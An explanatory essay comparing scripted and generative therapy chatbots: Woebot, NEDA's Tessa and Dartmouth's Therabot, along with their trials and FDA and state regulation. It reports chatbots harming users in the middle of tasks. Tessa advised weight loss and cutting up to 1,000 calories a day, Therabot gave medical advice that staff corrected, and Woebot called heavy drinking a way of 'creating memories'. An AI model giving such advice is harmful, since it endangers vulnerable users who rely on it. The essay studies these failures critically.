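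The generated text did well on safety. Staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules against things like diagnosis and medical advice. Four were still undesirable. Three answered in Spanish after a user typed something in Spanish. The fourth, which a clinician would surely have cut, told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

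With no failures in 2,207 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 740. Each person in the trial also received few generated replies, about 27 on average over 267 exchanges.

### When an approved passage is the wrong one

A scripted bot has no suitable reply if nobody has written one. A writer for Scientific American told Woebot about panicking over a work deadline and got stock questions about distorted thinking. Woebot and Wysa, another therapy bot, responded in much the same way whatever the writer's concern. The writer thought such replies would have been woefully inadequate during a real crisis.

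More passages would help, but the number needed grows quickly. Thirty problems, five moods and four kinds of home life make 600 combinations, and accounting for what the user said the day before would add more. The company would have to pay people to write and review a passage for each.

The bot can also misread a message. KQED describes a user named Payne, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and typed "suicide" into Woebot. Payne didn't want to die, but the disorder caused a fear of someday thinking about suicide. Woebot responded as if Payne were in danger and offered crisis resources. Payne said this could have made things worse for someone who hadn't already been through therapy. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, replied that the bot was not intended for people with OCD or as a crisis service.

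The message with a hotline number reached Payne, who had an obsessive fear of suicide, and it could seem to confirm that fear. Few reviewers would object to such a message. A less sensitive detector would spare people like Payne but would miss some people who really are in danger. A company also can't easily exclude the people its script doesn't suit, because a bot may not know a user's diagnosis.

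### How Tessa stopped being a scripted bot

Whether advice about food is safe also depends on who receives it. Counting calories is a normal part of many weight-loss programs, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association's (NEDA) chatbot, Tessa, recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). Futurism reports that it told users to cut up to 1,000 calories a day.

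Tessa started out as a scripted bot. WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023) reports that Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and a team at Washington University in St. Louis spent four years developing it with NEDA's funding. The version they studied could give only a limited number of prewritten responses. A member of the team told NPR (2023) that they chose this design because they knew AI wasn't ready for patients with eating disorders.

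Cass, the company that ran the software, then changed it. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 gave Tessa a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that it would not have approved it. The new feature probably produced the bad advice, since Thompson said the experts behind Tessa would never have scripted it.

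NEDA at first dismissed an advocate's complaint and later deleted its denial. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline in the last days of May 2023. Less than a week earlier, NEDA had announced plans to replace its human helpline staff with the bot.

By then the generative feature had probably been in place for at least five months. During that time, anyone who trusted Tessa because of the research on it was relying on evidence about a different system. When NEDA suspended the bot, WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) still reported that Tessa wasn't built with generative AI, which was true only of the original version. A script protects users only while the company running the software keeps to it, and users can't easily check whether it does.

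### Generated therapy with people watching

Therabot, a generative bot from Dartmouth College, relied on supervision instead of scripts like Woebot's. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot was available to 106 of them, who used it, and unavailable to the other 104. Users got daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using the bot for another four. Their depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%.

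All three groups improved significantly more than the people without access. However, the percentages compare users with their own condition at the start, and people on waiting lists often improve somewhat too, so the whole 51% can't be attributed to Therabot. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a scripted bot. Its participants had more serious problems than the students in Woebot's first trial and used their bot for longer, so comparing the two trials can't show which approach works better.

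The Associated Press reports that a person monitored every interaction. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth center behind the trial, says that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one correction for every eight participants. If Therabot replied once to each of the roughly 26,000 messages users sent, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

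The team trained Therabot on therapy dialogues they had written themselves, but it still sometimes gave advice they wouldn't have given. Unlike a bot that can only pick from clinicians' text, a model that imitates the text can depart from it.

Clinicians review a script once, however many people use it, but the work of checking generated replies grows with the number of users. At the trial's rates, a million Therabot users would need about 120,000 corrections, and somebody would have to read roughly 250 million replies to find them. Software could do some of the reading but would miss some of the errors. This extra checking is a major drawback of giving up the restriction, and reviews that compare only symptoms leave it out.

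Michael Heinz, who led the trial with Nicholas Jacobson, said of generative bots that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still not available to the public. The founder of Yara, another AI therapy app, closed it after deciding it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*).

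### Why Woebot closed and what regulators accept

Woebot did not win authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even though its replies were scripted. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) notes that in 2021 the agency gave the company's program for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation. That status can speed up a review, but it isn't permission to sell a treatment. In Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), Darcy says the app shut down because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Those requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which the FDA had given no guidance on testing.

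This is the founder's account, and competition may also have mattered. Rock Health's *2025 half-year funding* lists the causes as regulatory hurdles and advancing language models. By 2025, people could discuss anything they liked with a general-purpose chatbot. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, cites a ranking in which therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI that year. If users left Woebot for such chatbots, its restriction protected fewer people, and those who left were using products that the FDA had never reviewed as treatments.

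By mid-2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. In November 2025, its advisers considered a hypothetical prescription app that uses a language model to treat a depressed patient who refuses ordinary therapy. The advisers hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals. Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026.

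UpDoc, an app cleared by the FDA, helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan that their doctor sets. According to Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Woebot used a trained classifier to choose among fixed messages, whereas UpDoc restricts only the dose, which is the decision that could do the most physical harm. This works because the dose is separate from the conversation about it. The developer of a therapy chatbot can't restrict only the dangerous part in this way, because the conversation is the treatment.
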